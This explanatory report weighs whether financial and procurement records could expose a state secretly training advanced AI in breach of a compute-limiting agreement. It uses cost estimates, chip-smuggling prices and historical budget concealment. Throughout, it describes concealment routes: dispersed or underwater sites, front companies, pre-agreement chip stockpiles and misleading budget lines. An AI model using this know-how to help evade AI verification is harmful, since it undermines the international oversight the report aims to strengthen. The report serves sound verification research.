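# Financial and procurement evidence of a covert state AI program

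## Why look at money and purchases

Financial and procurement evidence is information about an activity from records of payment for it, such as bank transfers, company accounts, customs entries, tenders and invoices. Tax authorities and police use it routinely, and governments use it to catch suppliers of banned weapons programs. Researchers who study the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) have suggested that if states agreed to limit the training of advanced AI systems and one went on training in secret, the others might detect this from its purchases.

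No such agreement is in force, but detailed drafts exist. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) measures training in FLOP, or floating-point operations, the single arithmetic steps a computer performs while training a model. Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. An *H100-equivalent*, or H100e, is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, and the unit lets analysts add up different chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The paper lists secret state-backed projects inside member countries among the ways the agreement could fail. This report is about such a *covert program*, meaning large-scale AI training that a state runs in secret and in breach of an agreement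 it has joined.

A breach would take little hardware. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and 10,000 chips would need about three days. A state that wanted to compete with the best models would want many more chips than it would need to cross that threshold.

Satellites are the obvious way to look for that many chips. They are one of a state's *national technical means*, the monitoring it can carry out without the consent of the state it watches, and they work well against large data centers that nobody has tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts (MW), or 10,000 H100e, a figure that rests on a single analysis of satellite images. At 1,000 H100e, the cooling equipment looks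 like a hospital's. They do not rule out that sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e could stay hidden if the owner worked to conceal them. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, found that neither optical nor radar satellites could see a working data center on the seabed, and that its heat would rarely show at the surface. They still thought the sea a worse hiding place than a mine or an ordinary industrial building, mainly because large training runs need constant repairs by hand. A state could also scatter its chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, imagine 100,000 of them split among 20 sites, each using about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They expect training across such sites to become workable at a price a determined state would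 pay. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assume, as a deliberate worst case, that training split this way loses almost no efficiency.

A state still has to pay for its hardware under any of these arrangements. At the 2025 price, 100,000 H100s cost about $3 billion before any construction, and some hiding places require additional purchases. An underwater site needs pressure hulls, and only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines. It also needs a power cable from the shore, and Teague and colleagues estimate that perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a state that goes underwater to escape satellites may have to hire one of the few firms with the right experience, where an employee could reveal the project. A converted factory avoids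 these specialized purchases. Its equipment arrives in ordinary shipments, and the chips may be the only unusual item on the invoices. Purchase records are therefore likely to be most useful for finding exotic sites and least useful for finding ordinary ones, which are unfortunately easier to build.

*Financial intelligence* is information about hidden activity drawn from payments, accounts, ownership records and purchases. In an imaginary example, a ministry buys network switches through *off-budget spending*, using money from a fund that does not appear in the published budget. The switches are a *dual-use item*, a product with both ordinary and restricted uses, because telephone companies and AI clusters both need them. The ministry orders them through a *front company*, a firm that trades in its own name to hide the real buyer. A clerk at the firm's bank questions why a company without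 telephone customers needs so many switches, and the bank sends its government a *suspicious activity report*, a confidential notice about an unusual transaction. The analyst who reads the report then looks for the *beneficial owner*, the person or body that ultimately owns or controls the company.

*Building-block costing* estimates a program's cost by counting its parts and multiplying each count by a price. *Chip accounting* compares the chips that firms have made and sold with the chips that analysts can locate. A *likelihood ratio* measures how many times more likely a piece of evidence is if a covert program exists than if none does. Evidence with a ratio of 1 doesn't help analysts tell whether a program exists. A ministry's purchase of office furniture is an example, because the ministry would buy furniture with or without a program.

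### Who can see the records

The location of the clerk's bank in that example matters a great deal, because four kinds of observer might look for a covert program, and they have access to very different documents.

An intelligence service has the widest access. It can recruit an official in the finance ministry, intercept a supplier's messages or break into a company's accounts, which lets it see payments that never leave the suspected state. But Baker and colleagues point out that outsiders find it hard to check what a national service reports, and a government may refuse to show its evidence for fear of losing the source.

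A bank regulator sees less, but it has the legal right to demand records in bulk from the banks under its authority, including records of foreign customers who pay through them. "Bank regulator" here includes the government office that collects suspicious activity reports, which in the United States is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). The regulator cannot see a transfer between two accounts at the suspected state's own banks. That state's regulator could see the transfer, but it answers to the government running the covert program.

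An international inspectorate would have access to whatever records the agreement covered, such as declarations, chip registers, the books of declared sites, and perhaps suppliers' sales records. States may trust such a body more than they trust a rival's spies. But Baker and colleagues note that it would lack the intelligence capabilities of a major state and would depend on what governments chose to share.

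Open-source researchers have no official powers and work from company registers, published tenders, building permits, trade databases and commercial satellite images. These sources can still reveal a lot. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organization, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, while its catalog of data centers covers sites that house only 15 percent of the chips. The comparison is not quite fair, because the catalog includes only large sites, but it suggests that it is easier to find out who bought a chip than where it went. That is a reasonable argument for looking at purchases.

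Harack and colleagues call the state under scrutiny the Prover and the state that checks it the Verifier. They distinguish unilateral methods, which work without the Prover's help, from cooperative ones. The inspectorate depends on cooperation, while the other watchers mostly do not. They say unilateral methods can reveal broadly what a state is doing, such as its investment in computing or power, but seldom the details of what its computers calculate. Financial evidence has the same limit. An invoice can show that 20,000 chips went to a certain company, but not that the company trained a forbidden model on them.

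### Where the chips came from, and when

The evidence an observer can hope to find depends on whether the suspected state imported or made its chips and whether it acquired them before or after the agreement took effect.

| | Acquired before the agreement | Acquired after the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Imported chips** | The sales were legal. Sellers, shippers and often banks abroad hold records of them. The open question is where the chips are now. | Any sale outside the monitoring system is a warning in itself, and some of the records lie abroad. |
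| **Domestic chips** | The sales were legal, and nearly all the records lie inside the suspected state. Outsiders can estimate how many chips its factories made. | The chips have to leave a factory without entering the register. Outsiders can see imported machines and materials, and inspectors may see the factory. |

Monitors have the best chance of detecting chips imported after the agreement, because advanced chips come from a very narrow supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments could track every new chip from the factory to a monitored site. If they did, they would have to search for hidden stock only once, at the start.

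That one search is the hard part. When the sales took place they broke no rule of the agreement, so a bank had little reason to report them, and years may have passed since. Physical traces suffer from the same problem: Teague and colleagues observe that a power cable laid before monitoring began would leave no distinguishing signature. Nor can states simply wait for the old chips to become irrelevant as factories turn out new ones. The 2025 draft rejects that idea on the ground that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the world's total. Old chips can even gain in importance. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better training methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year, so that a model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024. On that trend, a stockpile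 too small to matter on the day of signature could be large enough two years later. (The draft would restrict AI research partly for this reason.)

When a state buys chips made at home, there is no foreign seller and often no foreign bank. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) names local manufacture and the use of older chips as ways around customs data. Local manufacture weakens bank data just as much, because a ministry that pays a domestic chipmaker in its own currency may leave no record outside the country. The factory is still visible. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could build a secret plant for frontier chips today, because such plants are too large and complex. If they are right, the thing to watch for is a known factory that sells part of its output off the books.

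### What others have proposed

Very little has been written about using financial intelligence to detect covert state AI programs. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements or their verification, of which six include satellites and two include financial intelligence. They classify financial intelligence as a way to keep new chips from reaching unmonitored sites and leave it out of their list of ways to find hidden sites. That seems too narrow, since a building contract or an electricity bill can lead to an address.

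Wasil and colleagues list financial monitoring as one of five national technical means, along with remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring and customs data. They suggest that governments could require banks to flag large or unusual purchases of specialized AI hardware, watch payments to known chipmakers, and compare the results with customs records. As a precedent, they cite a FinCEN example from the early 2010s, in which a bank's suspicious activity report led investigators to an international bribery scheme. The case ended in several arrests and the seizure of more than $100 million. They write that states could evade this monitoring mainly by using shell companies, which have little or no business of their own.

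The bribery case is encouraging, but it is only partly comparable to a covert state program. In the bribery case, the bank and the government that read its report were on the same side, and the offenders had to hide from both. In a covert program, the offender is a government with power over its own banks and company register. The precedent therefore applies to purchases abroad, where a foreign bank handles the money, but hardly at all to payments at home.

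Scher and Thiergart cover this method in a short table entry in their report, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. They reason that AI projects are very expensive, so a covert one might leave "a substantial money trail", and analysts could look at purchases of raw materials, chips and other data center components. They rate the method's feasibility "High" and estimate that it would take less than a year to set up. The only earlier work they cite for it is the paper by Wasil and colleagues.

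The "high" rating means only that they know of no major technological hurdle. All their ratings assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. They call their own assumptions "very optimistic" and say they have low confidence in most of the estimates. Most importantly, the rating covers only whether governments could start collecting the data, and the entry doesn't estimate how often the data would expose a program that a capable state was trying to hide.

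Baker and colleagues give financial evidence less weight. They build their scheme on six main layers of verification and list 15 further mechanisms as supplements, because these cover too little or because a cheat could get around them. Two of the supplements concern money and purchases. Auditors could check whether an organization's cash flows add up, though it might forge the documents, which would be harder if its staff could safely report to inspectors. Data centers also contain many specialized components besides chips, and the firms that sell them publish statements and could share sales documents in confidence. However, one of the six main layers is national intelligence work, which can include obtaining financial records. Their doubts therefore apply mainly to documents that the suspected state provides itself, and much less to records that someone else obtains or holds.

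A more ambitious idea is "AML for AI", named after the anti-money-laundering (AML) systems that banks run. Analysts would link company registers, customs records, building permits, requests for grid connections and job advertisements in one network, which might show that a new trading firm, a leased warehouse and an enlarged power line are connected. The idea is still very rough. Many of these records are public in the United States and some other countries, but a state that planned to cheat could stop publishing its own, and analysts would then have to rely on records from its foreign suppliers, shippers and banks.

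## What a covert program would cost

Before analysts can search for a covert program's purchases, they need a rough idea of what the state would buy, how much it would pay and when. They can estimate this with building-block costing. Two possible program sizes are 100,000 H100e, which Scher and Thiergart imagine split among 20 sites, and 500,000 H100e. If every chip counted as one H100e, these programs would hold only about 0.5 and 2.5 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, according to the count that Koopmanschap and Barten use.

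### Cash and yearly cost

The cash that a state pays over T years is

cash paid = K + R × T

where K is the capital cost (chips, servers, buildings, power equipment) and R is the yearly running cost (electricity, upkeep, staff). An accountant would instead spread the capital cost over the years in which the equipment is useful:

yearly cost = 0.24 × (servers and network) + 0.13 × (buildings and power works) + R

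The two factors come from Epoch AI, which uses them in a model of a typical American data center with 1 gigawatt (GW) of computing equipment. Each factor is the equal yearly payment that repays one dollar with interest over the life of the asset. For an interest rate r and a life of n years, it equals r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n). Servers have the higher factor because they become obsolete sooner than buildings. The data center in Epoch's model costs about $8.5 billion a year, but would cost $13 billion if the computing equipment lasted three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven.

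A bank handles the payment for a server once, usually around delivery, even if the buyer's accountants spread the cost over several years. Monitors should therefore expect most of a program's money to move during the year or two of construction, with much smaller payments after that. The yearly figure is more useful for judging whether a state could afford to keep a program going.

### The bill

The cost of a data center rises roughly in line with its electrical power, so the estimate starts with power. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) gives 10,200 watts for a server with eight H100s, or 1,275 watts per chip. At that rate, 100,000 chips would draw 128 MW, close to the 130 MW that Scher and Thiergart give. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds 14 percent for other computing equipment, for a total IT power of about 145 MW. Cooling and electrical losses would bring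 the whole site to roughly 200 MW, at the efficiency Epoch assumes for operators other than the largest cloud companies. The larger program would need about 730 MW of IT power and 1 GW in all.

Epoch AI puts the capital cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for buildings, land and utility works. Its earlier page, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, gives $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. The gap mostly reflects the different units rather than a fall in prices, since each gigawatt of server power corresponds to 1.14 gigawatts of IT power, and 44 divided by 1.14 is 38.6. Epoch's figure is typically $30 billion per gigawatt of total site power, so an analyst who multiplied a site's total power by the price per gigawatt of server power would overstate its cost by almost half.

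With H100s at the lawful mid-2025 price and the rest at American costs, the two programs would cost roughly this much, in billions of dollars:

| | 100,000 H100e | 500,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 3.1 | 15.6 |
| Rest of the servers, and networking | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| Generators, transformers and backup power | 0.8 | 4.1 |
| Cooling | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Building, land and other works | 0.7 | 3.5 |
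| Total capital cost | 5.5 | 27.6 |
| Electricity and upkeep, per year | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Research staff, per year | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Cash paid over three years | 6.4 | 29.7 |
| Yearly cost, with capital spread over its life | 1.4 | 6.4 |

The chip row uses the H100 price from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which works out at $31,250 per chip. The row below it is what remains of Epoch's allowance for servers and networks. It is the least certain number in the table, because a price "per chip" sometimes includes part or all of the server. For power and cooling, the table applies shares from the research firm Bernstein to Epoch's total. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports these shares as about 6 percent of the capital cost for generators and turbines, 5 percent for transformers, 4 percent for uninterruptible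 power supplies and 4 percent for cooling.

Electricity would be a minor cost. Epoch assumes that the equipment runs at 71 percent of its rated power on average, that cooling and losses add 14 percent, and that a kilowatt-hour costs 8.34 cents. On those assumptions, the smaller program would use about a billion kilowatt-hours a year, costing about $86 million. Upkeep is harder to estimate. Epoch's yearly total is $8.5 million per megawatt, of which capital and electricity make up about $8.4 million. That leaves about $0.1 million for maintenance, site workers, water and taxes, but rounding alone could double that figure or reduce it to zero.

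The staff row is based on an assumption of 500 researchers and engineers at $400,000 each, including overheads. It is the same for both programs because a cluster five times as large doesn't need five times as many researchers. Staff would then make up about 14 percent of the smaller program's yearly cost and 3 percent of the larger one's. A payroll three times as high would still cost less than the hardware.

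None of this includes the cost of hiding the program, but on the figures below, a state that could afford the chips could afford that too. If splitting the chips among 20 sites cost 30 percent more than keeping them together, as in Scher and Thiergart's example, it would add about $1.7 billion to the capital cost of the smaller program and $8.3 billion to that of the larger. In Epoch's model, all the power comes from the grid, but a state that wanted to keep its electricity use off a utility's books could build its own gas plant. Berg and Ho put generation for a 7.4 GW cluster at about $8 billion, or $1.1 billion per gigawatt, so a plant for the smaller program would cost about $0.2 billion.

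### What the state would pay for its chips

A state that bought chips in breach of an agreement would probably pay more than the lawful price. The best guide is the trade in chips that the United States has barred from export to China. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, cites a smuggler who reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 per chip. At that price, 100,000 chips would cost $5 billion and 500,000 would cost $25 billion.

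The smuggled price includes the servers, so it is fairer to compare it with the first two rows of the table combined, which total $18.9 billion for the larger program. On that basis the markup is about a third, or somewhat more after subtracting the cost of networking between servers from the lawful figure. The markup is 60 percent when compared with the lawful $31,250, which excludes servers.

A price for 2,400 chips may not hold for 500,000. CNAS's median estimate for all the AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 is 140,000, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. A buyer seeking several years' worth of that trade would push the price up, and prices have since risen steeply even without such a buyer. In late 2025 a server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips cost about $500,000 in the United States and 4 million yuan in China, only a little more. By April 2026 the American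 price was $550,000 and the Chinese price had reached $1 million, according to *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters report in The Standard. The report attributed the rise to a crackdown on smuggling and strong demand. In November Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* reported quotes of $3 million to $3.4 million that a Washington Post correspondent had collected in Shenzhen.

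The November figures are only asking prices, and people familiar with the trade warned that many of the sellers could be middlemen or scammers, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*. If a state did pay five and a half times the lawful price, the chip cost for the larger program would rise from $15.6 billion to about $86 billion.

Stricter enforcement means a covert program has to move more money, but this makes it only somewhat easier to spot, because the extra money may never leave China. The dealers who gave those quotes were inside China, so a ministry that bought from one would pay the markup at home, in its own currency. A foreign bank could see only what an earlier middleman paid the foreign supplier, which might be close to the lawful price. One Shenzhen dealer told the Post that his chips came from Hong Kong and that he didn't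 know where they had been before that.

Lawful buyers may not save money by choosing the newer chip. A server with eight B300s costs $550,000, or about $69,000 per chip. A B300 does more work than an H100, but it would have to do the work of at least 2.2 H100s to cost less than the mid-2025 price per H100e.

Domestic chips are the hardest to price because much of an Nvidia chip's price is the seller's margin. Bernstein estimates that the foundry that makes the chips receives only about $1.1 billion per gigawatt of data center built with Nvidia's GB200 systems. Scaled to the smaller program, that is about $0.16 billion, compared with $3.1 billion in the table's chip row. Memory makers receive a similar amount. A state that owned both the chip designer and the factory could therefore charge its own ministry a small fraction of the market price, or record no sale.

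A covert program's true costs might still be high. A less advanced factory discards more defective chips, and if the chips are weaker, the program needs more of them, and more power, for each H100e. CNAS found that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips, which suggests that those chips were a poor substitute at the time. The main difficulty for an analyst is that the sum a ministry pays a state-owned chipmaker doesn't reliably show how many chips the ministry received.

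### Chips bought before the agreement

A covert program would cost much less if the state already owned its chips. If it had lawfully bought the servers and network equipment before the agreement took effect, and left them out of its declaration, it would pay about $2.6 billion instead of $6.4 billion over the program's first three years for the smaller cluster, and $10.8 billion instead of $29.7 billion for the larger one. Around 60 percent of the spending would have taken place before the agreement, when it was allowed.

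The remaining spending is also less distinctive. In the smaller program, it consists of about $1.7 billion for the building and its power and cooling equipment, $0.6 billion for researchers, and $0.3 billion for electricity and upkeep. Construction firms, electrical suppliers and payroll offices would hold the records, and many ordinary projects produce similar ones.

If the state also had a suitable building with enough power, such as an old factory or a government data center, it would pay only the running costs, which are $0.3 billion a year for 100,000 H100e and $0.7 billion for 500,000. Over three years, that is 14 percent of the full cost of the smaller program and 7 percent of the full cost of the larger one. Research salaries would be the largest of the smaller program's running costs, at about twice the electricity bill.

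A stockpile of older chips can still be valuable. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, citing the Financial Times, reports that servers with A100s, a five-year-old chip model, roughly tripled in price in China within months and sold for as much as $82,000. A state that kept its A100s instead of selling them therefore had a rising opportunity cost, but one that produces no invoice or bank transfer.

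### A falling price for the same ability

Newer chips also reduce the bill, because they need about half as much power for the same work. Berg and Ho project that an American national project could gather 27 million H100e by the end of 2027 and run them on 7.4 GW, or 274 watts per H100e. That figure isn't comparable with Scher and Thiergart's 1,300 watts, because Berg and Ho multiply the chips' power by 0.4, assuming 40 percent utilization, and then add 10 percent for cooling and losses. A site has to be able to supply the full load. Without the two adjustments, Berg and Ho's figure is about 620 watts per H100e, compared with 1,275 for an H100 in its server.

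Epoch finds that the cost of AI chips per watt has stayed almost flat over time, so chips that need half the power for the same computing capacity should have about half the capital cost. At $38 billion per gigawatt, 100,000 H100e of these later chips would cost about $2.7 billion, and 500,000 would cost $13.5 billion. The newest systems may cost more per watt. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* covers the generation that Nvidia brought out in 2026, and at that price the two programs would cost $3.3 billion and $16.7 billion. Even then, each H100e would cost much less than in the table.

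Better training methods also reduce the cost, by a factor of about three a year, and a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year, according to estimates that Scher and Thiergart cite. Together the two trends cut the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability by a factor of about 3.9 a year. If a model required the whole of the smaller program this year, at a capital cost of $5.5 billion, an equivalent model would cost about $1.4 billion next year, about $360 million after two years, and less than $100 million after three. That last figure is below the value of the single smuggled order that CNAS describes.

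That calculation probably overstates how far the cost would fall for a state cheating on an agreement. Both rates come from a world in which researchers publish their methods and companies buy chips freely. The draft agreement would restrict the research, so the covert program would have to rely on its own staff's discoveries, on leaks, or on methods that were public before the rules took effect. A state with an old stockpile gains nothing from cheaper new chips, and a state that buys illegally may find prices rising, as they did in China during 2026. If better methods cut the cost by only a factor of 1.5 a year and chip prices did not fall, the $5.5 billion program would still cost $1.6 billion after three years.

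The cost also depends on the state's aim. Reaching a fixed, dangerous level of capability gets cheaper every year, but staying ahead of rivals does not, because they benefit from the same improvements and can spend the savings on more computing. If an agreement held everyone else back, a covert program could take the lead just by reaching that fixed level.

### Large sums and small shares

A great power could plausibly fit the full cost of either program inside its existing military spending, but a middle power would have trouble fitting in the larger one without visible cuts elsewhere. If construction takes two years, the larger program would cost about $14 billion a year during that time. A country with a defense budget of $300 billion would need to divert 4.6 percent of it in each of those years, or less than 1 percent for the smaller program. For a country that spends $50 billion on defense,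 the shares would be 28 percent for the larger program and 5.5 percent for the smaller.

Past national projects cost much more. Berg and Ho calculate that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost 0.4 percent of American economic output in its peak year, a share equal to about $122 billion today. The Apollo moon program peaked at 0.8 percent, or $244 billion. At $14 billion a year, the larger covert program would cost the United States about a ninth as much as the Manhattan Project did at its peak. In a country with a tenth of America's output, it would take roughly the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project did in that year.

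Lawful investment in AI is far larger than the cost of either program. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count made after their first-quarter results. The smaller program's capital cost equals less than three days of that spending, and the larger program's equals two weeks. If the state already had its chips and a building, running the larger program for a year would cost about as much as the four firms planned to spend in nine hours.

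The companies' spending is much easier to follow than a state's would be, because they report it to investors and increasingly need outside money to pay for it. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the capital spending of five American firms, the same four and Oracle, is on course to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026. A firm must then draw down its savings or raise money from lenders and shareholders, who will ask what it is building. A finance ministry that moves $14 billion from one budget line to another may never have to explain the purchase to anyone outside the government.

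## Finding hidden spending in state budgets

Officials running a covert program would still have to pay its bills from some account. The published state budget is the easiest of a government's financial records for outsiders to read, but it is also the one the government can word most freely.

### Where states put secret money

The simplest way for a government to hide spending is to put it in a classified budget line, disclosing the sum spent on secret work but not the details. The United States treats its main intelligence budget this way. In August 2013 The Washington Post published parts of that year's budget request, which Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency (NSA) contractor, had leaked. The government had already disclosed the total of $52.6 billion, but the leaked document showed that it included $14.7 billion for the CIA, $10.8 billion for the NSA and $10.3 billion for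 the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs spy satellites. Many outsiders had thought the NSA was a bigger agency than the CIA.

A breakdown like this gives an analyst smaller totals to compare a program with. Building the smaller covert program, with 100,000 H100e, would cost about $2.8 billion a year for two years. That is 5 percent of the full $52.6 billion but a quarter of the NSA's request, and anyone with both years' documents would notice an agency's budget growing by a quarter in one year. However, outsiders rarely get even one year's documents, and a government could keep its most sensitive project out of any document that many officials read.

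A misleading budget line hides the purpose of the money as well as the details. The American government paid for the first atomic bombs mainly in this way, and the Manhattan Project had cost about $2.2 billion by the end of the war, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, wrote in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) that his department had drawn on funds meant for the Army Corps of Engineers and on a line called "Expediting Production". In 1944 Congress put $800 million for the bomb under that heading. Catie Edmondson, a New York Times reporter who searched the records, said in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* that only seven or eight lawmakers knew what the money was for. She found no question about the line in the floor debates of either chamber, and thought she would have missed it herself.

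Members of Congress grew suspicious anyway, mostly because of what they saw or heard outside the budget. Patterson reported that the project employed 120,000 people, struggled to recruit more, and had set off rumors of waste and expensive housing. A Senate committee led by Harry Truman decided to visit the site at Pasco, Washington, but the War Department refused to let it in. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, later persuaded Truman to drop his inquiry, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. Representative Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican who toured military sites at his own expense to look for waste, realized something unusual was happening at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, because the Army wouldn't let him visit.

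In February 1945, "Expediting Production" had run short, and Patterson had to ask a House subcommittee for permission to transfer other funds into it. He told the members in a closed session that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far, and declined to answer several other questions. Engel then threatened to demand an investigation. Two friendlier colleagues suggested showing him a rough breakdown of the department's spending on land, roads, housing and industrial plant. Patterson recommended this because he expected it to satisfy Engel for a while. Engel could have received accurate figures for all of these categories and learned nothing about a bomb.

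The Manhattan Project is therefore only partly encouraging for monitors. The people who asked questions were elected representatives who controlled the money, a power foreign analysts would lack. They were also reacting to a workforce of 120,000, whereas the cost estimate for a covert AI program assumes 500 researchers and engineers, plus the construction crews.

Off-budget spending can draw on money that military units raise themselves. Some Chinese units have had permission to sell land or surplus food. In *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, lists those sales among the items missing from China's official defense figure. Writers on China often use "off-budget" more loosely, for any military spending outside the defense budget. Much of that spending is publicly reported. China publishes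 a central budget for the People's Armed Police (178.8 billion yuan in 2025), and the United States pays for its nuclear weapons through the Department of Energy. An analyst can add such items back, although CSIS notes that the police figure probably leaves out a lot.

States also leave military costs in the accounts of local governments and state-owned firms. Chinese provinces pay some of the operating costs of military bases. Walsh's *Expenditure Debate* explains that much of the Soviet military effort was mixed into the work of various industrial ministries, and the Soviet biological weapons program operated partly behind a nominally civilian organization. These accounts are hard to use even when an analyst can get them, because a state-owned firm can sell to the military below cost and absorb the loss.

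### Counting the parts: the CIA and the Soviet Union

The CIA spent decades estimating what the Soviet Union spent on defense, and building-block costing was its main method. Its analysts counted the weapons and troops they could detect and worked out what each would have cost in the United States. They then converted the dollars into rubles, using a separate conversion ratio for each type of equipment:

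spending in rubles = sum over all items of (quantity × dollar price × rubles per dollar)

The official Soviet budget was little help in estimating defense spending. Time reported that the budget listed 17.8 billion rubles for defense in 1970, while the CIA estimated about 29 billion.

The conversion ratios were the weak point. Analysts knew few real prices for Soviet weapons, so they relied largely on the prices of similar civilian goods. Their last full collection of those prices followed a 1955 Soviet price reform, and they had been updating it with estimated price trends for 20 years, according to Business Week's *The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets* (1977). A ratio that is half what it should be halves the estimate for that kind of weapon, even if analysts count every weapon correctly.

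In May 1976 the CIA published a much higher estimate of Soviet defense spending in 1975. Under a broad definition of defense, like the one the Soviets might have used, the estimate rose from 34 billion rubles to between 55 and 60 billion, according to Noren in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*. Business Week published figures that fit a narrower, American definition, under which the estimate almost doubled. The second-to-last row below is what remains after subtracting the other items from the totals.

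| Soviet spending in 1975, billions of rubles | Before revision | After revision | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, development and testing | 9.2 | 10.0 | 9% |
| Troop pay, food and personal equipment | 8.5 | 10.5 | 24% |
| Maintenance, replacement and operations | 4.3 | 11.0 | 156% |
| Weapons and military construction | 5.5 | 21.0 | 282% |
| Total | 27.5 | 52.5 | 91% |

The CIA learned that it had underestimated Soviet defense spending when one of its analysts and one from the Defense Intelligence Agency obtained classified Soviet documents on the country's defense costs. The documents showed that the CIA's estimate for 1970 was only about half of what it should have been. An analyst told Business Week that economic analysis would probably never have caught the error. A former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency said that colleagues tried to suppress the evidence until James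 Schlesinger, a former secretary of defense, insisted on a review. Some outsiders had already come closer to the truth by disputing the CIA's method. An official at the Department of Defense (1975) thought that defense took 10 to 20 percent of Soviet national output, while the CIA put it at 6 to 8 percent. The CIA's revised figure was 11 to 13 percent.

The CIA explained that Soviet arms factories were about half as efficient as it had believed, so each weapon used more of the country's resources. It attributed about 90 percent of the increase to a better understanding of prices and costs, and said its view of the size of Soviet forces had not changed. Business Week doubted that this explained the whole increase. Halving the assumed efficiency would double the estimate for weapons and construction, but that estimate had almost quadrupled. The magazine suggested that the CIA might also have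 underestimated the quality or number of the weapons, or might simply have scaled up its figures to match the Soviet documents.

Under either explanation, a gap between a state's total spending and the cost of its known forces can exist without a secret weapons program. The Soviet gap was 25 billion rubles, nearly as much as the entire earlier estimate. If the CIA was right, most of that money had gone on weapons it already knew about, and an analyst who attributed the gap to a secret program would have been badly wrong.

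When the CIA used building-block costing, it could count missiles but misjudged their prices. Analysts looking for a covert AI program have the opposite problem, because the lawful price of an AI chip is public but nobody has counted the hidden chips. They can use the method to estimate what a program of a given size would cost, but not to show that the program exists. The method is better at ruling programs out. Noren describes how CIA economists rejected one forecast of fighter and missile production in the communist countries as too high, because it would have slowed the growth of heavy industry and required a far larger electronics industry. Analysts could use the same reasoning to show that a poor state suspected of running 500,000 H100e could not have paid for them.

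### Totals, remainders and trends

An analyst who doesn't trust a government's figures can at least check whether they agree with one another. If a defense ministry declares spending of $100 billion and itemizes $90 billion, the declared total can contain at most $10 billion in classified lines. This check can't catch a misleading budget line. The American figures for 1944 could have added up, because the $800 million for the atomic bomb was counted under "Expediting Production".

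The check also needs a detailed budget. China divides its defense spending into only three categories: personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment. These categories cover all the spending, so there is no remainder to investigate.

Tracking one budget line over several years is more promising, because a large project makes the line that hides it grow. *Mr. R. Helms' briefing notes on Soviet defense spending and economic policy* (Helms, 1967) applies this method to Soviet science spending. The Soviet government planned to raise its science budget by almost 11 percent, and Richard Helms, then director of the CIA, thought this budget probably covered most of the country's military and space research. Growth in a civilian budget line could therefore be a sign of a growing military effort.

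In China, the obvious budget line to watch is equipment, which took 42.4 percent of declared military spending in 2024. At the same share, the line would be worth about $117 billion in 2026. Building the larger covert program, with 500,000 H100e, would cost about $14 billion a year for two years and would increase the line by 12 percent if officials recorded the money there. But according to CSIS, China's 2019 defense white paper gives the breakdown only for 2010 to 2017, and the UN has since published it only for 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2024. Spending on a program built in 2018 and 2019 would therefore not appear in any published breakdown.

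Analysts who think they know the trend can misread even a complete series. After the 1976 revision, the CIA said for years that Soviet defense spending was rising by 4 to 5 percent a year. In 1982 it looked again and found that spending on weapons had been flat since 1975. If spending on weapons and construction stayed at 21 billion rubles, an analyst who assumed 4.5 percent annual growth would have overestimated it by about 6 billion rubles by 1981. Noren reports that senior people at the CIA and the Pentagon strongly resisted the new estimate, which came as President Reagan's military buildup was gaining speed.

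### How much does China spend?

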